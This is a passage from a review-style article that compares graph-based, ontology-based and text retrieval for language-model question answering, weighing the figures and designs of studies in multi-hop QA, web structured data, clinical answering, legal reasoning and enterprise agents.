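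On HotpotQA and two other multi-hop sets, GPT-4o mini judged 66.5%, 63.7% and 37.0% of LinearRAG's answers correct. The figures were 64.3%, 55.0% and 35.0% for HippoRAG2, and 58.6%, 43.0% and 29.6% for text retrieval. On the medical questions, LinearRAG led text retrieval by only two points. The researchers were testing their own method and had an incentive to tune it well, but LinearRAG uses no triples and beat the systems that extract them. Much of the benefit of a graph may therefore come from linking passages that mention the same thing, rather than from naming the relation between two things.

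### What a graph costs to build and search

Xiang and colleagues measured the cost of indexing one novel of about 56,000 tokens, and the average length of the prompts for questions about the novels:

| System | Model tokens to build the index | Seconds | Tokens per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | – | – | 879 |
| HippoRAG2 | 329,993 | 97 | 1,008 |
| Fast-GraphRAG | 251,817 | 282 | 4,204 |
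| Microsoft GraphRAG, local | 654,673 | 292 | 38,707 |
| LightRAG | 474,172 | 710 | 100,832 |

Building these graphs used between four and twelve model tokens for every token of the novel. The prompt lengths are less certain, because the paper's text says LightRAG's prompts were about 10,000 tokens long, while its table gives ten times as many. The text and table agree that HippoRAG2's prompts were barely longer than those of text retrieval, so longer prompts do not explain its ten-point lead in reasoning about novels.

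Han and colleagues also counted the tokens used to search and answer. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, HippoRAG2 scored 52.5% using 17.4 million tokens in total, while text retrieval scored 51.1% using 4.9 million. Most of the extra tokens went into searching, which is repeated for every question. However, once its index was built, community GraphRAG retrieved material faster than the text retriever.

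LinearRAG uses no language-model tokens to build its index. It processed a collection of 10 million tokens in 51 minutes, while HippoRAG took almost four hours and used 35.6 million language-model tokens.

### JSON-LD in web pages

Many websites embed structured data (JSON-LD) in their pages to describe products, places or articles to search engines. In *Structured Linked Data as a Memory Layer for Agent-Orchestrated Retrieval*, Volpini, Raad and colleagues (2026) tested whether this data also helps a language model answer questions. All four work for WordLift, a vendor whose linked-data platform supplied the structured data.

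The researchers wrote 349 questions about 158 entities from four sites: an outdoor-gear shop, a legal-funding company, an Austrian tourist region and WordLift's own blog. They prepared three versions of each page. The first was plain, with any JSON-LD removed, the second included the JSON-LD, and the third was a redesigned "entity page" with JSON-LD, a written summary, visible links to related entities and instructions for AI agents.

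Gemini 2.5 Flash answered from the ten best documents in the standard setup. In the other setup, an agent could also follow links and search WordLift's graph. A seventh condition gave the agent a richer entity page with a table of facts and named links. Gemini 3.0 Flash then scored every answer from 1 to 5:

| Pages | Retrieval | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Standard | 3.62 | 3.01 |
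| With JSON-LD | Standard | 3.89 | 3.33 |
| Entity page | Standard | 4.69 | 4.45 |
| Plain | Agent | 4.36 | 3.98 |
| With JSON-LD | Agent | 4.40 | 4.00 |
| Entity page | Agent | 4.70 | 4.38 |
| Richer entity page | Agent | 4.85 | 4.55 |

Volpini and colleagues report that adding JSON-LD raised accuracy by 0.17 points in the standard setup, a small effect (d = 0.18, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences). But the means in their table, 3.62 and 3.89, differ by 0.27, and the scores for the separate sites reproduce those means. The published test statistics fit about 310 pairs of answers instead of 349, so the tests may have omitted some questions, though they don't mention omitting any.

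Almost all of the gain came from the legal site, where accuracy rose from 3.36 to 4.20. Accuracy fell slightly for the shop and the blog. The test was also weak, because the search index covered only about the first 20,000 characters of each page and the JSON-LD typically began around character 18,500, so the index missed much of it. The small effect is therefore poor evidence that JSON-LD is useless to a model that receives all of it.

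The redesigned pages had a larger effect (d = 0.60 in the standard setup), but they also contained more information. A plain page about an Austrian restaurant might give only a web identifier for a related entity, while the redesigned page gave facts about that entity. Accuracy for the tourist region rose from 2.19 to 4.92. The shop's plain pages already showed prices and specifications, and its accuracy stayed at 4.9. This suggests that the added facts mattered more than the layout, but Volpini and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this separately.

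The reference answers came from the same structured data as the entity pages, so a model that repeated an entity page would match them closely even if another source contradicted that page. Independent answers, checked by people, would be a fairer test.

The agent improved accuracy by 0.74 points with plain pages but by only 0.01 with entity pages. Writing the needed facts into the page may therefore be an alternative to having an agent look for them.

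### Searching for datasets with and without metadata

Structured descriptions can also help an agent find usable data. In *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?*, Chen, Alrashed and colleagues (2026) gave two Gemini 2.5 Pro agents 58 queries such as "air quality baltimore". One agent searched the web through Google, and the other searched Google Dataset Search, an index of 90 million dataset descriptions taken from structured markup. The researchers work for Google, which built both search engines.

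| Result | Web search | Dataset Search |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered | 56 | 40 |
| Datasets returned | 164 | 112 |
| Highly relevant | 60.4% | 60.7% |
| On a page with machine-readable data | 48.7% | 71.4% |
| Met all three criteria for usable data | 28.0% | 46.4% |

The agents found equally relevant material, but searching metadata led more often to files that software could use. The difference in the number of fully usable datasets was small, 52 against 46, because the Dataset Search agent returned nothing for 18 queries. Chen and colleagues suggest searching the metadata first, then the web if that fails.

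The study's third criterion, after relevance and machine-readable data, was that the page be a dataset record with metadata. Dataset Search has nearly the same requirement for including a page, so the criterion favors the Dataset Search agent. A classifier had also removed about 80% of the marked-up pages because their markup was invalid or misused. The result is therefore evidence for a cleaned index of datasets. The study did not test whether either agent would then answer a question correctly.

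### Why structure cannot take all the credit

Each of these comparisons changes more than structure. A GraphRAG system also has a model read the documents in advance, searches them differently and often supplies more text. The entity pages contained extra facts, and Dataset Search had its own ranking and filter. Any of these differences could raise a score even if the triples did not help. The overall lead nearly vanished when Han and colleagues matched the number of tokens, and accuracy improved when LinearRAG removed the relations.

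A buyer choosing between two products may not need to know which part caused the gain if the test resembles the buyer's own work. The test should include questions that the records cannot answer, because several graph systems did worse on them. The low scores for triples are a poor guide for a company that already keeps prices and certificates in a database. Han and colleagues' triples came from a model that missed about a third of the answers, whereas a purchasing database can supply its records directly.

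## Clinical studies

A correct medical answer can be worded in many ways, and errors range from trivial to dangerous, so researchers often ask clinicians to judge the answers. Three studies from autumn 2026 did this for questions about treatment. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a system that answers questions about ready-made traditional Chinese medicines for children with flu (*A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza*). Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of answering questions patients might ask after surgery (*Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*). Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) used a model to check hospital prescriptions for errors (*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*).

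| Study | Comparison | Raters | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Same model with and without a graph | Three specialists in traditional Chinese pediatrics | At least one factual statement without sufficient evidence |
| Prabha and colleagues | Graph, text retrieval, or both | Three clinicians | An answer that at least two raters called incorrect |
| Liu and colleagues | Same model with and without drug information | Two senior pharmacists, with a third for disagreements | Any statement that contradicts the package insert or established guidance |

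In the first two studies, the raters did not know which system had written an answer. All three studies report kappa, which compares the raters' agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each mark 90% of answers correct, they will agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 95%, kappa is 0.72. The overall kappa values in these studies lie between 0.76 and 0.86, so the raters applied much the same standard. But that standard favored some systems, because Li and colleagues and Prabha and colleagues both took their reference answers from the same material that their systems searched.

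### Medicines for children with influenza

Li and colleagues built their graph from 142 publications, 113 of them randomized trials. A language model extracted the facts and people checked them. Each fact links to its source passage, and where two sources give different doses, the graph keeps both. When a user asks a question, the model identifies what the user wants to know, and the software fills in a prewritten database query. This avoids a problem with queries written by a model, which can be spoiled by invented relation names. The prompt instructs the model not to add medicines, doses or safety information, and to say when the evidence is insufficient.

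DeepSeek-Flash answered 80 questions both with and without the knowledge graph. The raters could not settle two of the 80 pairs of answers. In the other 78 pairs, 11 answers from the model alone contained an unsupported statement, and none from the graph system did (adjusted p = 0.002). Zero in 78 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5% for the graph system.

The graph system's answers averaged 3.05 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 2.02 for the model alone, but their scores varied so widely that many must have been poor. Li and colleagues do not report how many replies stated only that the evidence was insufficient. Such replies would not count as unsupported statements.

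They also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the graph from that of the strict prompt. Canedo's results show how much such a prompt can matter. Twenty of the questions asked about the sources of evidence, which a model without access to those sources cannot easily answer. No version searched the text of the publications, so the study supports grounding but does not show that the graph was necessary.

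Five physicians then tried the system for 10 to 15 minutes each. All five reported finding the publication behind an answer, but one could not find the passage within it.

### Why a graph alone failed after surgery

Prabha and colleagues wrote 250 questions. Thirty were about unrelated things such as the weather, which the systems should decline to answer. All three systems used Gemini 2.5 Flash and the same collection of postoperative guidance. The table shows the share of correct responses:

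| Questions | Graph alone | Text retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (250) | 56.0% | 94.8% | 96.8% |
| Routine and emergency (220) | 50.9% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Emergency only (20) | 65.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Unrelated (30) | 93.3% | 83.3% | 93.3% |

Software extracted the graph from the guidance using fixed rules, with eight types of entity, such as symptoms and medications, and five types of relation. The system matched words in each question to entries in the graph, then followed relations for up to two hops. Patients often use words that differ from those entries. Prabha and colleagues give the example "can I have a glass of wine?", which may match no entry even if the guidance covers alcohol.

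The graph system answered nine of ten questions about pain management correctly, but none of ten about diet and two of ten about nausea, sexual activity or travel. These topics need explanation that isolated facts seldom provide. The system rarely declined to answer, but gave short, incomplete answers averaging 63 words, compared with 135 for text retrieval.

For each question, the graph system fetched about eight text passages along with its triples, as many passages as text retrieval supplied. It therefore seems to have failed largely because the graph led it to the wrong passages, and the triples themselves may not have been the main problem. Prabha and colleagues describe its score as a lower bound for graphs of this kind and expect that linking the entries to a standard medical vocabulary would raise it.

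The two-point lead of the combined system over text retrieval is not statistically significant. It comes from five questions that only the combined system got right, with none the other way round. If the two systems were equally good, the chance that all five would fall on the same side is:

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

The researchers compared three pairs of systems, so they multiplied the p-value by three, which gives p = 0.188. In the subgroup results, three of the five questions were unrelated ones that the combined system correctly declined, and only two concerned a patient's care.

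The design also protected the combined system from doing worse than text retrieval. When the combined system failed to produce an answer of its own and text retrieval had a usable one, the software copied that answer word for word. This fallback determined 44.8% of the combined system's output. Prabha and colleagues did not test the system without it.

In a separate measurement of hallucination, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged its own answers. It was instructed to count fabrications, contradictions, and misleading or unsafe advice that the reference answer did not support. The estimated risk of hallucination was 43.6% with the graph alone, 13.2% with text retrieval and 10.8% with both, and the last two did not differ significantly. Every version used retrieval, so these figures do not show whether any of them hallucinated less than the model alone would have.

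Overall accuracy weights every question equally, which hides the most dangerous errors. Text retrieval and the combined system each mishandled five of the 20 emergencies. Both systems failed to send two patients to urgent care, one with a suspected blood clot and one with sudden loss of feeling in an arm.

### Prescriptions checked against package inserts

Liu and colleagues grounded their model in text rather than a graph. They divided package inserts into five fields, such as dosage and interactions, and stored 583 entries under drug codes. For each drug in a prescription, the software looked up the code and added the text to the prompt of Qwen3 14B, an open model running inside the hospital. Many graphs also support exact lookup by identifier, but here no relations linked one drug's entry to another's, so the result is evidence for grounding in general rather than for graphs in particular.

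The model hallucinated on 42 of 213 prescriptions (19.7%) without the inserts and on 10 (4.7%) with them. Invented or mistaken drug interactions fell only from 16 to 8, while other errors, such as wrong doses, fell from 26 to 2. Most of the remaining interaction errors occurred on prescriptions with more than two drugs, where the model had to combine several inserts.

An interaction is a relation between two drugs, so a graph that records each known interaction as a triple might help with these errors, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. Their sample contained no clinically significant interaction, so they could count false alarms but could not tell whether the model would detect a real one. The hallucination rates are probably too low, because the pharmacists judged only the problems that the model reported and did not count false reasons for approving a prescription.

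### Facts that a model already knows

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, whose models could answer questions about invented medical facts only with a graph, also tested real exam questions. They used MedQA, a set modeled on the US medical licensing exam, and PrimeKG, a public biomedical graph. One version supplied triples near the entities in the question. In another, a model wrote database queries, 82% of which returned something. There were no raters, because the questions are multiple choice. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

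| Model | No graph | Nearby triples | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 |

None of the differences is significant, although the test was too small to rule out an effect of a few points. The full test did not reproduce the pattern from an eight-question pilot, in which the graph seemed to help weak models and hurt strong ones.

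Another experiment shows that the new information mattered more than its structure. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru wrote 80 questions about 40 invented facts that appeared only in text. A model that read the relevant passage answered all of them correctly, and so did a system that first turned the passages into a graph. The graph system needed 40 model calls instead of 80, because the software could answer repeat questions by looking up the stored fact. Both researchers are affiliated with Samyama, whose graph database they tested, but the exam results and the success of plain text don't promote that product.

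A new fact can also be easy to guess. When asked which of several drugs approved in 2026 treats a given condition, models without a graph were right about 84% of the time, because drug names contain clues. For instance, names ending in "-penem" belong to a family of antibiotics. The models reliably failed on only one of the 13 drugs. The names of the buyer's suppliers, Alder and Birch, don't indicate who holds a certificate.

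Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that a graph helps only with facts that a model has neither learned nor can infer. Newer results suggest that this is slightly too strict. Bellucci, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records*, gave two models access to SPOKE, a graph that combines dozens of expert-maintained biomedical sources. The questions asked about links between genes and diseases:

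| Model | Multiple choice, no graph | Multiple choice, graph | True or false, no graph | True or false, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.2% | 90.2% | 90.0% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 87.6% | 93.2% | 91.6% |

Only the multiple-choice gains are significant. Much of this knowledge is public and could have been in the training data, yet the models did not recall it reliably. In one question, both models chose a well-studied gene linked to addiction, but the correct answer was a lesser-known gene that SPOKE links to both of the diseases named. With the graph, each model also got wrong about 6% of the questions it had answered correctly without it.

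Soman, Rose and colleagues (2024) reported in *Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language models* that the SPOKE knowledge graph raised Llama 2's score on their multiple-choice questions by 71%. They drew the answers from public biomedical databases much like those that SPOKE combines, so the test favors the graph.

Bellucci and colleagues also gave the models 100 research tasks on hospital records, such as counting the patients who had received a statin. A physician and a bioinformatician scored the results from 0 to 2. Adding the SPOKE knowledge graph to the records raised the average score from 1.05 to 1.27 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.84 to 1.02 for Claude. Claude improved on tasks that needed only the records, but not on those designed to need the graph as well, so its gain may not have come from the facts in SPOKE. Scores fell on 22 tasks for GPT-5.5 and 15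 for Claude, often because the model wrote a faulty query or mishandled medical categories.

### The reported fall from 63% to 1.7%

*Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a much larger improvement. It credits Ali, Taha and Morsey, writing in the *Journal of Biomedical Informatics*, with using an ontology and a knowledge graph to reduce hallucination in clinical answers from 63% to 1.7%. It also reports an accuracy of 98% for the graph system and 37% for ChatGPT-4.

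Each pair of figures adds up to about 100%. The 63% equals the share of questions that ChatGPT-4 did not answer correctly, so "hallucination" here may mean any wrong answer, including an omission or a refusal. ChatGPT-4 is also an old baseline, and if the graph system used a different model, the improvement reflects that change too. Tuan and Sanyal do not report the number of questions, the raters or the model that read the graph. Without those details, the figure cannot be compared with the results of Li and colleagues or Liu and colleagues and should carry little weight.

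### The breadth and quality of the evidence

In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, Basu and Huynh (2026) reviewed 44 studies published up to April 2025, 12 of which involved knowledge graphs. They rated 11 of the 44 high quality, 26 moderate and 7 low. Common weaknesses were small test sets and a lack of clinical validation.

Basu and Huynh report that knowledge graphs reduced hallucinations by 25% to 45% and retrieval-augmented generation by 30% to 50%. These ranges can't be used to rank the two methods because the studies used different tasks and definitions, and most assessed effectiveness qualitatively. Basu and Huynh judged the results too varied to combine in a meta-analysis. They add that studies with positive results are more likely to be published.

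Some of the evidence is also indirect. Seven of the 44 studies are themselves systematic reviews. Basu and Huynh cite the survey by Agrawal and colleagues as if it demonstrated that graphs reduce hallucination, but it reviews other people's experiments. They describe their figure of 85% to 95% for human oversight as a reduction in hallucinations in one place and as accuracy in another, which are very different measures.

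### Clinicians' decisions and patients' outcomes

None of these studies measured patient outcomes or tested whether a graph changed a clinician's decision. Some researchers have measured decisions made with other kinds of support.

Liu and colleagues had two junior pharmacists review prescriptions with and without the model and its package inserts. The pharmacists found 34 of 62 faulty prescriptions unaided and 61 with help, and the average review time fell from 2.3 minutes to 1.1. They also accepted five of the model's 15 false alarms. The reviews took place after the prescriptions had been issued and did not affect anyone's care. The unaided reviews used no model, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the inserts from that of the model.

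*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for stroke treatment decisions. The system summarizes the case, follows four steps based on clinical guidelines and chooses among fixed options, without using a knowledge graph. Twelve physicians reviewed cases from 161 patients, with or without the model's advice by random assignment. Their choices matched the hospital specialist team's in 88.6% of decisions with advice and 73.1% without.

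The precision of that result is uncertain. According to the methods section, only one physician reviewed each case, which would give 161 decisions. The published confidence interval is far too narrow for 161 decisions. It would fit nearly 2,000, about the number there would be if all twelve physicians had reviewed every case.

In separate tests of the models without physicians, Yan and colleagues' framework reduced the average share of cases with a hallucination from 33.6% to 20.6%. A system's advice can therefore improve decisions even if such systems still hallucinate often, perhaps because physicians can disregard some errors.

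*Evaluation of DeepSeek with a RAG-based knowledge base in preoperative assessment* comes closest to testing the effect of supplied knowledge. Junior physicians assessed patients before joint replacement under five conditions: unaided, with either of two DeepSeek models, and with either model plus a knowledge base. The odds of a correct assessment were 1.82 times as high with DeepSeek-R1 and the knowledge base as with DeepSeek-R1 alone, and 1.58 times as high as without any model.

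Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.87, so the physicians did slightly worse with DeepSeek-R1 alone than with no model, though that difference could be due to chance. The same calculation gives 0.63 for the other model, DeepSeek-Chat. A model without suitable facts may therefore make inexperienced doctors' decisions worse. None of the five conditions compared a graph with text, so the benefit of the knowledge base is not evidence that the facts should take either form.

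## Studies of legal and business decisions

The buyer's choice combines facts with a rule: buy from the cheapest supplier that holds the certificate V20 requires. A model can read both in its prompt and pick a supplier itself, or it can translate the request into a query or a set of assertions and let ordinary software work out the answer. Researchers often credit the ontology with the gain in either case, even though the model applies the rule in the first and software applies it in the second.

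### A hearsay rule applied by software

Hearsay is a statement made out of court that someone offers in court to prove that what it asserts is true. US courts generally do not admit it. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, divide the work of recognizing it between a model and a reasoner, a program that derives conclusions from logical rules:

1. An expert writes an ontology that defines the kinds of entity, the possible assertions about them and the rule.
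2. The model reads the case and picks out the statement, what it asserts and the disputed issue.
3. The model decides which of the ontology's assertions hold and gives a reason for each.
4. The reasoner applies the rule to those assertions.

The rule for hearsay, with s for the statement, a for what it asserts and l for the issue, is:

```
Statement(s) and OutOfCourtStatement(s)
  and hasAssertion(s, a)
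  and introducedForLegalIssue(s, l)
  and provesTruthOfAssertion(s, l)
  -> Hearsay(s)
```

Two cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks, show how it works. In one, a witness testifies that her friend Susan told her Tom was in town. In the other, a lawyer points out that Arthur once told Bill, in English, that he thought Mary had robbed the bank.

| | Susan's remark | Arthur's remark |
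|---|---|---|
| Disputed issue | Was Tom in town? | Did Arthur know English? |
| Made out of court | yes | yes |
| Offered to prove that it is true | yes | no |
| Result | hearsay | not hearsay |

Arthur's remark shows that he spoke English, whether or not Mary robbed anything. The reasoner fails to derive that the remark is hearsay, and the system takes this as a "no", even though the reasoner has not proved that the remark isn't hearsay. The system would also answer "no" for Susan's remark if the model overlooked it.

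In both cases, the model has to determine what the remark is meant to prove, which is the difficult step. If it gets this wrong, the reasoner will correctly apply the rule to a false assertion. A lawyer can still find the mistake because the system stores every assertion. These assertions determine the verdict, so the record shows what the verdict was based on, but the reasons the model gives for them may not reflect how it arrived at them.

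### Eleven models on three tasks

Sadowski and Chudziak compared this method with few-shot prompting, in which a model sees four or five solved examples and then answers directly. Besides hearsay, they tested whether a scientific abstract describes a method being applied to a given task, and whether a statement about who may join a clinical trial follows from the trial's criteria. Each task had 94 test cases. The table gives F1 in percent, first with few-shot prompting and then with structured decomposition:

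| Model | Hearsay | Method application | Trial eligibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 67.6 → 84.8 | 91.8 → 93.3 | 64.0 → 75.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.8 → 84.8 | 72.9 → 93.5 | 81.0 → 76.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75.7 → 86.4 | 94.0 → 87.4 | 66.7 → 81.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 47.2 → 66.7 | 76.6 → 90.7 | 66.7 → 67.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 69.7 → 76.9 | 75.3 → 94.4 | 70.1 → 76.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 74.4 → 58.3 | 82.6 → 76.9 | 62.2 → 65.8 |
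| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0 → 79.1 | 76.2 → 90.7 | 74.1 → 80.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.3 → 78.4 | 82.6 → 94.5 | 74.1 → 69.9 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5 → 77.6 | 83.1 → 93.3 | 62.2 → 55.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 77.9 → 74.1 | 81.1 → 83.8 | 77.6 → 82.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 73.6 → 68.3 | 82.2 → 79.7 | 80.5 → 86.8 |
| Average | 73.2 → 75.9 | 81.7 → 88.9 | 70.8 → 74.4 |

Across all tasks, average F1 rose from 75.2% to 79.8%, a statistically significant gain. But scores fell in 10 of the 33 combinations of model and task. Claude 4.5 Haiku lost 16 points on hearsay and 6 on average, and Qwen 3 did slightly worse overall. Among the individual tasks, only method application showed a statistically significant gain, so the small improvement on hearsay could be due to chance.

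Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that stronger models benefit more because they extract assertions more accurately. That explanation fits the two Claude models and the two Gemini models, but not GPT-5 Nano, which had the largest average gain despite being one of the smallest models in the test.

Recall rose from 69.0% to 84.7%, while precision fell from 85.3% to 79.4%, so the system missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms. This trade-off suits a first screening that a lawyer will check, but not a final ruling on evidence.

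### What the reasoner contributed

To measure the reasoner's effect, Sadowski and Chudziak kept the ontology's definitions and the extraction steps but had the model, rather than the reasoner, give the final verdict. Average F1 dropped to 70.1%, below few-shot prompting. Breaking the question into parts therefore made answers worse unless software combined the parts.

The reasoner added 0.7 points on hearsay, 8.5 on method application and almost 20 on trial eligibility, even though trial eligibility has the simplest rule. The model judges whether the statement follows from the criteria, and the rule classifies it accordingly. One line of ordinary code could do the same, so the experiment is not evidence that the rule has to be in an ontology language. The benefit seems to come from preventing the model from giving a final answer that contradicts its own judgment.

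Asking for more assertions did not help. In one version, the model also had to judge the opposite of an assertion, such as whether the statement was made in court, so that it would give an explicit "no" instead of leaving the assertion out. This lowered average F1 from 79.8% to 74.8%.

The method also needs a rule that gives a definite answer. On a diagnosis task, where the same symptoms can fit several illnesses, the method scored 14.5%, while few-shot prompting scored 97.9%. The buyer could use a rule like that to decide whether Birch is qualified, but not to predict whether it will deliver on time.

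The two researchers, from Warsaw University of Technology, wrote the ontologies themselves and took the cases from public datasets. They did not test the system with lawyers or trial staff.

### Right decisions after wrong steps

A system can skip a rule and still reach the right decision. In *From Business Events to Auditable Decisions*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 42,000-yuan expense claim that must be routed through a company's approval graph, where a policy excludes some approvers. Their system, LOM-action, copies the graph, deletes the excluded approvers (three of the 17 nodes) and uses a tool to find the shortest path through the remaining nodes.

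Another system that searched the full graph without applying the policy would return the same answer if the shortest route happened to avoid the three excluded approvers. But it might send the next claim to someone who has no authority to approve it.

To detect this, Zhu and colleagues score the chain of tool calls as well as the answer. A call counts as correct only if it has the expected function, arguments and place in the sequence. F1 here measures overlap with the expected calls instead of with the correct answers. The test has 11 kinds of task with 100 cases each. The results, in percent, include four simple tasks, such as listing a node's neighbors, and two in which a policy restricts the graph:

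| | LOM-action | Doubao-1.8 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks: accuracy | 93.82 | 80.00 | 80.18 |
| All tasks: tool-call F1 | 98.74 | 24.42 | 36.21 |
| Simple lookups: accuracy | 100 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Simple lookups: tool-call F1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Is there a permitted connection? Accuracy | 100 | 66 | 64 |
| Is there a permitted connection? Tool-call F1 | 98.7 | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| Shortest permitted path: accuracy | 98 | 98 | 96 |
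| Shortest permitted path: tool-call F1 | 95.9 | 60.2 | 67.1 |

The paper's overall F1 figures do not match the averages of its scores for the separate tasks, which are 99.5%, 10.6% and 24.5%, but the gap is large with either set of figures.

The last two rows show correct decisions reached through incomplete steps. Zhu and colleagues explain that the shortest path in the full graph was often also the shortest permitted one. Skipping the policy changed the answer more often when the question was whether any permitted connection existed, and on those questions the two baselines were right only about two thirds of the time.

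The zeros for simple lookups presumably reflect answers read directly from the graph in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues inspected 50 of Doubao's answers about whether two nodes were connected, and 47 were correct without any tool call. They attribute this to parametric knowledge, but a model cannot remember a graph that researchers sampled for the test. Reading a small graph correctly is not a reasoning error, though it leaves no log for an auditor, which may be a separate problem for a company.

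The baselines had the same 19 tools, and the requests stated the policies, so they had the information they needed. But LOM-action is a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on 2,200 examples of the same 11 tasks, including the expected calls. The baselines had no training on which sequence of calls would be scored as correct. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to train the same model without the policy step to separate the effect of the design from that of the training.

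Correct tool calls did not guarantee a correct answer either. In one task, LOM-action had to assign audit slots so that no two conflicting roles shared one. It made every expected tool call, but no tool covered the final calculation. The model did that calculation itself and was right in only 46% of cases.

All the graphs were synthetic and had 20 to 30 nodes. The researchers work for Yonyou, a Chinese business-software company that is developing the system.

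### The same ontology as text and as a check

*AgentOnto* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2027), written for a data-mining conference, provides the clearest comparison between the two uses of an ontology. The AgentOnto system answers requests for data analysis using an ontology that describes business entities, defines measures and links both to database columns. The model writes a plan that refers to these entries, and software checks the plan, compiles it into a database query and runs it. The system can also ask for clarification or decline a request.

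The test had 606 requests about World Bank development data and US air quality. Every system used the same model, GPT-5.6 Terra. These are averages over the two subjects, in percent:

| System | Requests handled correctly | Returned results that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model with database schema in the prompt | 23.3 | 80.1 |
| Model with ontology in the prompt | 51.4 | 50.9 |
| DIN-SQL, the best rival system | 55.0 | 44.0 |
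| AgentOnto with the same ontology | 95.9 | 5.5 |

With the ontology only in the prompt, half of the results the model returned were wrong. When software also used the ontology to check and compile the plan, about one in eighteen was wrong. Both versions received the same ontology and database, so the 44.5-point difference came from how the system used them. Pan and colleagues did not test the plan, the check and the compiler separately.

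The paper's main comparison, 87.5% against 55.0%, is for the complete system, which must first build its own ontology from a database, documents and examples. Part of that lead comes from the choice of requests, because a quarter of them were ambiguous or unanswerable and the right response was to ask for clarification or decline. The rival systems, which mainly write queries, returned a result for at least 92% of requests on average. A system that always returns a result could not score above about 75% on this test, even with perfect queries.

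A company may well want this ability to decline, but the test would be more convincing if outsiders had designed it. Pan and colleagues, from Beihang University and the company Omaha AIGC, prepared the benchmark and used another GPT-5.6 model to create and review the reference answers.

### Grounding enterprise agents through the prompt alone

Tuan and Sanyal, whose second-hand clinical figures appear in the previous section, also ran an experiment on 50 tasks in finance, insurance and healthcare. The tasks included interpreting a measure, citing a regulation and answering as a particular manager would. Three models did each task three times under four conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs. No software applied rules to the answers, and the quality check added in the fourth condition flagged weak answers without changing them.

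The other three conditions gave the model no background, about 2,000 tokens of plain text, or about 3,000 tokens of structured ontology. The plain text came from the same source as the ontology. These are Claude Sonnet 4's average scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Industry | No background | Plain text | Ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial technology | .66 | .94 | .77 |
| Insurance | .71 | .78 | .79 |
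| Healthcare | .63 | .92 | .81 |
| Vietnamese banking | .47 | .77 | .76 |
| Vietnamese insurance | .45 | .72 | .74 |
| Average | .58 | .83 | .77 |

Background given as an ontology and as plain text both helped, and the ontology had no overall advantage. For Claude, the two did not differ significantly on any of the four measures. For Gemma 4, the ontology was significantly better at keeping answers consistent with a manager's role.

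Tuan and Sanyal conclude that grounding helps most where a model's parametric knowledge is weakest. The ontology raised one model's scores by .28 to .29 in the Vietnamese industries but by an average of .12 in the other industries, and the other two models showed a similar pattern. This agrees with the clinical finding that a graph helps most with facts absent from training.

The plain-text results make the pattern less clear. Plain text raised scores by .28 in financial technology and .29 in healthcare, as much as in the Vietnamese industries, so much of the contrast comes from the ontology's poor results in two English-language industries. Low starting scores also leave more room for improvement, and the researchers measured what the models knew only through those scores.

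Some answers got worse with the ontology. The score fell from 1.00 to .42 on a question about levels of the payment-card security standard, and from .81 to .50 on one about the combined ratio, a common insurance measure. Tuan and Sanyal suspect that the added context displaced what the model already knew. With plain text, the scores on the same questions were 1.00 and .93, so the ontology's structured form or extra length is a more likely cause than grounding itself.

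The scoring favored answers produced with either kind of background, because the correct answers came from the ontologies of a commercial-style agent platform that Tuan developed. A model without those ontologies had to guess the platform's own benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4 scored every answer, including its own, and no human experts checked the scores.

### The 2023 data.world benchmark

An older test did much to popularize the idea that graphs make business answers more accurate. Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, asked GPT-4 43 questions about an insurance database. In one condition, the model read the definitions of 13 tables and wrote a query in SQL, the usual database language. In the other, it read an ontology of the same data and wrote a query in SPARQL, a language for querying graphs. These are the percentages of runs that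 returned the right result:

| Questions | Database directly | Through the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Simple report, up to four tables | 25.5 | 71.1 |
| Calculation, up to four tables | 37.4 | 66.9 |
| Simple report, more than four tables | 0 | 35.7 |
| Calculation, more than four tables | 0 | 38.5 |
| All | 16.7 | 54.2 |

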